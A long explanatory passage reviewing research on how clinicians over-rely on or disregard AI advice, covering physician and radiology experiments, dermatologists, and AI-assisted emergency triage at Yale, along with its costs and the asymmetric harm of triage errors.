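In most of these experiments, clinicians had to spot the AI's error from the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let physicians detect it from patients' outcomes. In two online experiments, 105 and 118 self-reported physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

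In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
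| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the low label and 3 of the 30 with the high label. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, withholding it meant six or seven fewer recoveries among patients with the low label and one or two fewer among those with the high label.

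The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels harder to refute. Judging a drug requires knowing how patients do without it, but a physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three untreated. She sees many treated patients get better and credits the drug. This explanation works less well for the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 of the low-sensitivity patients untreated and most of them recovered anyway.

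Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians acted sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons could justify giving the drug according to the labels. They are a weaker defence of the physicians' ratings of the drug's effectiveness, which should have been based on the recovery rates.

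The AI's labels only partly explain the table's rating of 67.6 for a useless drug. People often overrate treatments for diseases that mostly clear up by themselves, and these physicians rated the drug 47.2 even where the AI had predicted a weak response. The labels account for the difference of about 20 points between the two groups.

### Experience, time pressure, difficulty and confidence

Experience reduces over-reliance in several of these studies, but it seems to protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by suggestions that were too high. The British readers, who were also experienced, coped well with false alarms but still overlooked many of the cancers the AI missed. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, draws the same contrast in an editorial that Hall quotes. This contrast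 also fits the older finding that more experienced airline pilots made more errors of omission.

Rosbach and colleagues measured experts' reliance on AI with a version of the weight of advice, in which 1 means adopting the AI's estimate. The average was 0.51, and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The calculation pooled good and bad advice, so it cannot show whether the experienced experts were more selective or just less influenced by the AI in general. Choudhury and colleagues found more sign of selectivity. Participants with more than 10 years' experience trusted the AI no less overall, but their trust dropped further when its advice was wrong. The researchers regard this as a lead for further work because it comes from a secondary analysis of a small sample.

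Less experienced clinicians also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for detecting collapsed lungs, cites Taiwanese research in which the most junior readers improved the most with AI. Keeping AI from junior doctors to protect them from its errors would also deny them its benefits. In the study itself, emergency specialists also gained 42.6 points on subtle cases.

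Time pressure made errors larger but not more common in the pathology experiment, where experts estimated half of the images against a 10-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong 19 times in each condition, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. That comparison is fragile because it rests on so few cases. The experts also moved their estimates further towards the AI's under the countdown, 0.54 of the way compared with 0.48. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, people with a 45-second limit accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations and people without one accepted 49.5%, but the two groups saw different cases. Both time limits differ from the pressure on a crowded ward, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

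Difficult cases seem to reduce people's ability to tell right advice from wrong more than they increase trust in the AI. Choudhury and colleagues' participants trusted the AI less on cases they found hard, but on those cases their trust also depended less on whether the advice was right. In the neck-artery study, most of the new errors occurred near the boundary between two categories, often where the scan report was ambiguous. Sánchez suggests that the ease of checking matters. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that the AI has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the British readers' results, since a missing mark is harder to check than a mark.

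The link between confidence and reliance on AI depends on when researchers measure confidence. Pathology experts who were confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt confident when using the AI relied on it more. The second link may simply mean that people feel surer after a computer agrees with them.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor sign that AI advice is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the AI than without it, but their confidence was not related to the AI's accuracy. Doubting the advice also offers little protection against following it when it is wrong. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, by about 0.8 points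 on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability as another influence on automation bias. These experiments hardly test its effect, because no participant could harm a patient or face a complaint.

### Why AI can still improve care

One large randomised trial of AI advice in real care had a good result. The Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

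Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so there were no more false alarms with AI. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

The trial compared the total effect of two ways of working, not how often radiologists followed wrong advice, so it does not contradict the laboratory results. The total effect depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and radiologists are 32 percentage points less likely to catch those cancers because the AI did not flag them, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points, which radiologists can offset by raising their detection rate for the other 90% of cancers by about 3.6 points. In Taib and colleagues' test set, where the AI missed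 35% of the cancers, they would have to raise their detection rate for the rest by about 17 points to offset the loss.

Some over-reliance may well have occurred in Sweden. Based on the published rates, about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group were diagnosed with breast cancer between a clear screening result and their next scheduled screening. The radiologists may have overlooked some of those 82 cancers because the AI did not mark them. If so, the AI still helped them find more cancers than it led them to miss.

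Screening with AI was more sensitive, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, but the number that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It did show that AI-supported screening found more cancers with much less work, without a measurable rise in the number missed.

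Evidence from other tasks also suggests that AI helps clinicians on average. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, cites reviews from the same year in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The results varied widely between models and types of case, and the reviews found a substantial risk of bias in the underlying studies. In breast imaging, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* notes that a week after the British eye-tracking study, the same journal published research in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of specialists.

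Developers can reduce missed cancers by having the software also mark less suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues favour setting the threshold for marking to limit missed cancers, since their readers dismissed many false alarms. But those readers took longer on scans with more marks, spending a median of 25 seconds on a scan without marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

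The balance could also change as clinicians get used to the AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who started using AI that spots growths during colonoscopy. When they worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or a seasonal change might explain the fall. If the doctors had instead become less watchful, they would be less able to notice a growth that the AI had missed.

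## Why do experts also disregard AI advice that is right?

In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations but also rejected about one in six of the right ones. Distrust leads people to reject good advice, but it can't explain the results of another experiment, in which 227 radiologists worked with an AI that few of them thought inaccurate. The radiologists moved towards its predictions, yet on average became no more accurate.

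### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularised the term and tested one cause of the behaviour. In a typical study, participants forecast how well real MBA students had done, then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. Before choosing, each participant saw how the model had done on practice cases, how they had done themselves, both or neither.

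In the first study, choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose it.

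Seeing mistakes lowered participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Control over the forecast seems to make people more willing to use a model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

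Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite among lay people, who relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. When they forecast the chart positions of pop songs, for instance, they moved their estimates 37% of the way towards advice attributed to an algorithm, but only 21% of the way towards advice attributed to other people.

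The two findings are compatible. The song forecasters had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they were comparing its advice with that of strangers. In most of the earlier studies, people compared the model with themselves. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Even the people who preferred algorithmic advice moved their estimates less than halfway towards it. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be people's usual tendency to give their own opinions extra weight.

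Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. A summary of a talk by Logg, published by the research firm NSI, identifies them as national security professionals. But experts sometimes override an algorithm because they have private information. Researchers have to control what the expert knows to separate good reasons for overriding it from bad ones.

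### The experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues did this in a study first released in 2023 and revised in November 2025. They recruited most of their radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

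The radiologists saw only the X-ray for some patients. For others, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from X-rays alone, so Agarwal and colleagues could control whether the radiologists had information the AI lacked. One group of radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another group judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In both groups, the researchers could measure how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's judgment of the same patient.

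The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues took the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' probabilities were 22.6 percentage points away from the right answer on average. Adding the clinical history reduced this error by only 0.9 points, or 4%. Adding the AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Given the margin of error, the AI could have reduced the error by up to about half a point, but an AI that beats three-quarters of radiologists should have helped much more.

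The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, as their answers were 18% closer to those predictions when they could see them. Few thought badly of the AI. In a closing survey, only 16% said it was inaccurate and 13% said it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. Laziness is also a poor explanation for why they disregarded correct advice, because they spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI's predictions, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

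Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Seeing the prediction helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the condition was absent. The losses are puzzling because someone who weighs evidence correctly should not do worse on average after receiving more of it.

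### Counting the same shadow twice

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of the Grether model to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own judgement. The correct weight for each is 1, but the best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.87 for their own judgement. Underweighting the AI's evidence in this way is called automation neglect.

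Automation neglect cannot by itself explain why the AI made some judgements worse. A radiologist who gives too little weight to good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues therefore infer that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. This error, which economists call correlation neglect, can move a judgement in the wrong direction.

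Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a lung condition, and a radiologist notices a shadow on 200 of the X-rays. The AI gives each patient one of three well-calibrated scores.

| | AI score 4% | AI score 30% | AI score 60% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | None | 100, of whom 40 are ill | 100, of whom 60 are ill | 200, of whom 100 are ill |
| No shadow | 700, of whom 30 are ill | 100, of whom 20 are ill | None | 800, of whom 50 are ill |

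The radiologist sees a shadow and correctly puts the chance of illness at 50%. Then she sees that the AI's score is 30%. Of the 100 patients with a shadow and a score of 30%, 40 are ill, so she should lower her estimate to 40%.

If she treats the score as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate instead. A score of 30% looks like a warning because it is twice the 15% rate among all patients. The AI gives this score to 60 of the 150 ill patients (40%) and 140 of the 850 healthy ones (16%), a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Multiplying her even odds by 2.4 gives a 71% chance of illness. But the score already reflects the shadow, and 30% is low for an X-ray with one.

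Automation neglect partly protects her from this mistake. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, the ratio of 2.4 shrinks to about 1.3, and her estimate still moves in the wrong direction, but only to 56%. A trainer who persuaded her to take the AI more seriously, without teaching her about the overlap, would push her estimate from 56% towards 71%.

The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas correct weighing would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the judgements by what double counting should do to them:

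| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of judgements | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate in the right direction, but not too far | 25% | −11.1 points |
| Moves it in the right direction, but too far | 54% | +3.3 points |
| Moves it in the wrong direction | 22% | +4.3 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference.

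The exact weights are less certain than the pattern. If the model assumes that radiologists allow for the overlap, the estimated weight on the AI's evidence rises from 0.26 to 0.49, though that is still about half the weight on their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis.

How many radiologists the AI outperforms also depends on who defines the right answer. When the other participants' opinion replaced that of the five experts as the standard, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. This standard favours the participants, who may share the same habits, and the main findings about accuracy held under it. But it makes the radiologists' reluctance to follow the AI look less unreasonable.

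### Dividing the cases instead of combining the judgements

If radiologists cannot combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital might do better to give each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs. Based on the AI's prediction, each case goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who can see the prediction, whichever minimises the combined cost of errors and the radiologist's time. They valued that time at about $10 per patient.

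If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, the share of cases that should go to radiologists rises to about half, mostly to radiologists who do not see the AI's prediction. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient was healthy, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. The most accurate division of cases would result in fewer errors than sending every case to an unaided radiologist, and would save about $5 per patient.

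This conclusion applies to how radiologists currently use AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that if radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in many more cases, so training that taught them to do this would change the recommendation. The experiment gave radiologists instructions and 50 practice examples, but no long course of training.

Nobody in the experiment worked under the proposed system. A radiologist who received only the cases the AI could not settle would soon realise that each one was doubtful, and might read them differently. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, but an X-ray can show several. A newer AI would need its own calculation, because the best division of cases depends on where the AI is weak.

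### Dermatologists who barely moved

Under-reliance was more obvious in a newer experiment. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to rate 24 skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw the opinion of a simulated AI, which they knew was right about 80% of the time, and could revise their rating.

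| First judgement and AI advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Corrected their answer in 139 (10%) |
| First judgement right, AI wrong | 569 | Abandoned their correct answer in 82 (14%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, when copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. In the 1,953 cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, the AI was right 71% of the time. The dermatologists changed their answer enough to affect the score in only 11% of those cases.

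The scoring slightly overstates how stubborn the dermatologists were. A rating had to be above 60 to count as malignant, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 on a malignant lesion was still scored as wrong. But their average weight of advice was only about 0.1, meaning they moved about a tenth of the way from their first rating toward the AI's advice.

The dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 56% of the cases where the AI was wrong, mostly because their first judgements were already wrong. Without a record of those first judgements, the dermatologists could have seemed over-reliant on the AI.

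The dermatologists did not learn which advice had been right until the end, so unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, they were not reacting to confirmed errors. Those who said they trusted the AI less relied on it less. Those who were more confident in their first judgement also changed it less after seeing the advice, which was partly justified because confident dermatologists tended to be more accurate.

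Some resistance to AI is deliberate. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey of how dermatologists would react if an AI contradicted them. If they thought a lesion was benign and the AI suggested cancer, 76% said they would be more likely to do a biopsy. If they suspected cancer and the AI suggested the lesion was benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to do one. A missed melanoma can kill, while a needless biopsy usually leaves a small scar, so it is sensible to require stronger evidence to skip a biopsy than to do one. But a dermatologist who follows this policy will also biopsy many lesions that the AI correctly called benign.

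### Do novices over-rely and experts under-rely?

Researchers often summarise the evidence by saying that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, similarly reports that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output.

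Several findings support the rule. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a survey of 50 general practitioners, only 10% disagreed with an AI's wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion, and those who knew more about dermatology did better. The national security professionals lost accuracy by discounting algorithmic advice. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Hal Arkes and others in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and performed worse.

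Another possible reason is the effort of repeatedly comparing an AI's advice with one's own opinion. Wolczynski and colleagues offer this explanation for the results of an experiment in which people received AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions and were never told whether it was right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, even though all of it was appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI gave advice on only some of the decisions. The researchers also cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found AI results so demanding to work with that they stopped using them.

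But experts also follow wrong advice. Experienced British mammogram readers, for example, missed many more cancers when the AI had not marked them. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which 12 board-certified dermatologists classified images of moles and melanomas, first alone and then with a working AI. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the 223 dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment. Yet their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, a far larger gain than the 223 dermatologists made.

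Experience also predicts less than the rule implies. More experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study trusted the AI less and relied on it less, but the part of the effect that ran through trust was tiny, as twenty extra years of practice would lower the weight of advice by only about 0.02. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of the 227 radiologists' data, in which neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted how much the AI would help them.

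"Expert" also means different things in these studies. Wolczynski and colleagues measured how knowledgeable people believed they were, which may reflect overconfidence as much as skill. Küper and colleagues counted years in practice, but people with more years in their sample were not more accurate.

An expert can rely on AI less than a novice does without relying on it too little. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and its errors are independent of the expert's. A specialist who is right 90% of the time alone will be right in 69% of her disagreements with the AI, so without further information she should keep her own answer. For a trainee who is right 60% of the time, the AI will be right in 73% of disagreements, so he should usually switch. Both would be behaving as the rule describes, and neither would be making a mistake. The 223 dermatologists were on average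 much closer to the trainee's position, but they behaved like the specialist.

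## What happens when emergency departments give staff AI triage advice?

Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System gave triage nurses AI advice about real patients who were waiting for care, unlike the experiments on dermatologists and radiologists. The departments started using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department introduced it with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

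### From three probabilities to one level

Levin and colleagues describe the tool, which estimates each patient's probabilities of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. According to the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), the model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each department has its own version.

The software then uses thresholds to turn the probabilities into a triage level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for level 2 is a 5% risk of critical care. The software would recommend level 2 for a man whose risk was 8%. If his risk were 4%, and his risk of surgery were also below its threshold, the software would choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 according to his probability of admission. It would do the same if his risk of critical care were 0.1%.

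The nurse sees the level but not the probabilities, so she cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. The software also gives her reasons in words, using a method called Shapley values to work out how much each fact raised or lowered the patient's risk. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that clinicians prefer plain-language summaries to technical charts.

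The nurse then records whether she agrees and enters her own triage level. Because the advice comes first, the hospital has no record of the level she would have chosen alone.

### Shorter stays and more low-urgency patients

| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
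| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Most of the change was a shift from level 3, which has long waits, to levels 4 and 5, which often lead to the fast track. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell, but their number hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), because the departments saw more patients overall. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

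Nurses with the tool moved many people to the low levels, which would be dangerous if some of them were seriously ill, but they also gave urgent levels to a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. High-urgency patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* Nurses seem to have changed which patients they considered urgent, and not just rated patients more leniently. They put more older patients in the urgent levels and more younger ones in the low levels. Chest pain became more common among low-urgency patients, and shortness of breath became more common among high-urgency ones.

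The study had no comparison department working without the tool during the same months. The six months before the tool's introduction and the six months after also fell in different seasons, with different illnesses, and the study ran through the pandemic. The staggered starts help somewhat, since a single bad winter would not have fallen at the same point in all three comparisons. The study did not establish whether patients ended up healthier.

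### Nurses who agreed with the tool and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who often agreed with the tool to nurses who seldom did. The high-agreement nurses generally identified at-risk patients better than the AI alone, while the low-agreement nurses always did worse than the AI alone. The researchers warned that the high-agreement nurses may simply have had better clinical judgement, which would also have helped them see when the advice was right. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nurses would do better by agreeing with the tool more often.

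The same pattern can appear even if nobody reads the advice. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the nurses'. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases, and a nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%. The nurse who agrees with the AI more often is more accurate than it is, and the other nurse is less accurate.

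A nurse who copied every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the AI. If the high-agreement nurses did better than the AI on the same patients, they were not just copying, and their overrides must have helped on balance. The low-agreement nurses would have scored better by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides must have done harm on balance.

That score is limited because it is based on the outcomes the AI was built to predict. A woman with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but may go home the same day. If a nurse overrides the AI's low-urgency recommendation and rushes her in, the override looks like a mistake in the record because she needed neither surgery nor intensive care.

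Nurses' predictions may add little to a model's when the question is whether a patient will be admitted, which is what separates levels 3, 4 and 5. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by Epocrates, nurses at triage predicted admission with 81.6% accuracy and a model with 85.4%. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. But nurses can use what they see to spot the rare patient who is about to collapse, which is a different task from predicting admission. Hong and colleagues report that AI's inability to take in non-verbal cues is a major barrier to professionals' trust in it.

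### Who gains from faster triage

The economic follow-up by Levin and colleagues shows why a hospital might want nurses to accept the advice. Revenue at the three departments rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million, as they treated 9.6% more patients without extra staff or space. The researchers then estimated costs in two ways:

| | Hospital's view | Public policy view |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Most costs stay fixed when visits rise | Every visit costs the same |
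| Extra cost | $2.9 million | $14.5 million |
| Extra operating margin | $12.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Highest price per visit at which a tool that raises efficiency by 5% pays for itself | $66.02 | $4.69 |

The break-even prices apply to a department with more patients than it can handle. Where demand is steady, faster care brings in no new patients and saves money only if the hospital can cut overtime and agency staff. The hospital's break-even price then drops to $8.00.

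Other causes besides the tool probably contributed to the gain. In the model for a full department, shortening stays by 5% makes room for about 5% more patients. Visits rose by almost twice that, so much of the increase needs another explanation, such as demand recovering after the pandemic. Revenue came from the hospitals' billing records, but costs and margins were estimates from the model.

The people who studied the tool have a financial stake in it. Johns Hopkins University developed it and licensed it to Radiometer, part of the Danaher Corporation, which also funded the economic study. Levin and colleagues disclose that Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for another Danaher company and are entitled to royalties from the tool. Six of the eight authors report some financial link to Danaher. Hinson and Taylor also co-wrote the original triage study, and Taylor has received research funding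 from a Danaher subsidiary. These links do not make the results wrong, but researchers have many choices about what to adjust for in a before-and-after study, and nobody without a stake in the tool has yet repeated the study.

### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

The triage advice appeared on the nurse's screen automatically, whereas staff can easily ignore a tool they have to open. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built on several language models that advises emergency doctors. For four weeks, one unit of a large hospital's emergency department had the system and a parallel unit did not. The study followed 1,138 patients.

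Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could be due to chance.

Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

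Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the fall within a shift, although a growing queue of patients would have the same effect. But it does not easily explain why use more than halved over four weeks, since doctors start each shift rested. Some may have tried the system out of curiosity and found it of little use because its advice, even when appropriate, only confirmed what they were about to do. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing where it was worth the time.

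Staff could be saving effort both when they accept AI advice that is already on the screen and when they ignore advice that takes several clicks to reach. A busy department could therefore see over-reliance on one tool and disuse of another in the same shift. A hospital that measured only how often doctors accepted the advice they opened would miss the disuse.

### Few studies connect overrides to outcomes

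To learn whether overrides help patients, researchers need to record what the AI advised, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient, but few do. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of 45 studies, found that 33 measured clinicians' performance with AI and 18 measured their actions, such as whether they agreed with the advice or switched to it. Only five measured performance, actions and attitudes together. The 33 studies of performance nearly always measured the quality of decisions, such as the percentage that were correct, and none used patients' later health as its main measure.

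Research on emergency care has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) included 19 studies, of which 14 were cross-sectional or retrospective. Most of the others were reviews, and none was a randomised trial. Such studies can show that a model would have predicted past patients' outcomes better than a standard triage scale, but not what nurses would have done with its advice. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a wider review from September 2026, found that eight of 20 studies tested tools in live or prospective settings, mostly at single hospitals. Some of the eight reported benefits, including faster treatment of heart attacks and fewer deaths among high-risk patients, but an overall benefit to patients does not show when staff were wise to override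 the AI.

In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that use an AI tool. Nurses who felt free to question or override the tool without being blamed had more favourable attitudes towards using it. This is an association between answers on one questionnaire. The researchers did not count overrides, so they could not tell whether these nurses overrode the tool more often, or for better reasons.

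A hospital could find out more by running the software for every patient but hiding its advice during randomly chosen shifts. It would then know what nurses do in similar cases without the advice. It would still have to account for the effect of triage itself on outcomes.

### Why the direction of an error matters

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. INFORMS (2026), an association for operations research, gives the example of a 69-year-old man with a small cut on his head after an earthquake. He looks fine and is walking around helping others, but he takes a blood thinner and could be bleeding inside his skull. He may die if he waits, but if staff scan him at once and find nothing, he has used a scanner slot that someone else needed.

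Nurses often under-triage or over-triage patients without AI. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study of 96,071 visits to a Brazilian hospital, compared the triage levels nurses assigned with those doctors assigned after they knew how each visit turned out. About 17% of the nurses' levels were wrong. Under-triaged patients were more likely to be admitted or become critically ill, and over-triaged patients were less likely to.

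Staff can also correct over-triage more easily than under-triage, because a quick test may show that the patient can wait. The American College of Surgeons has suggested that trauma services can accept over-triage rates of 25% to 35% but under-triage rates of only 5%, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

Both over-reliance and under-reliance can cause either error:

| What the nurse does | Type of error | Result |
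|---|---|---|
| Accepts a level that is not urgent enough | Over-reliance | A sick patient waits |
| Rejects a correct urgent level | Under-reliance | A sick patient waits |
| Accepts a level that is too urgent | Over-reliance | A stable patient takes a bed |
| Rejects a correct low level | Under-reliance | A stable patient takes a bed |

A rate of over-reliance combines mistakes that differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose a nurse and the software initially disagree about 200 patients. The software recommends urgent care for 100 of them, of whom 30 are seriously ill, and waiting for the other 100, of whom 10 are seriously ill. If the nurse treats all 200 as urgent, she makes 160 errors, accepting 70 wrong recommendations and rejecting 90 right ones. A colleague who lets all 200 wait makes only 40 errors, but each one leaves a seriously ill patient waiting. If under-triage is more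 than four times as harmful as over-triage, the nurse's 160 errors do less harm in total than her colleague's 40.

However, every time her policy moves a stable patient forward, someone else who may also be sick has to wait longer. That delay does almost no harm on a quiet night but can do a lot in a full department, so whether the same override is right may depend on how busy the department is. If all the nurses at the Yale hospitals had accepted only advice to raise a patient's urgency, few patients would have moved to the fast track, and the departments would probably have lost much of the time they saved.

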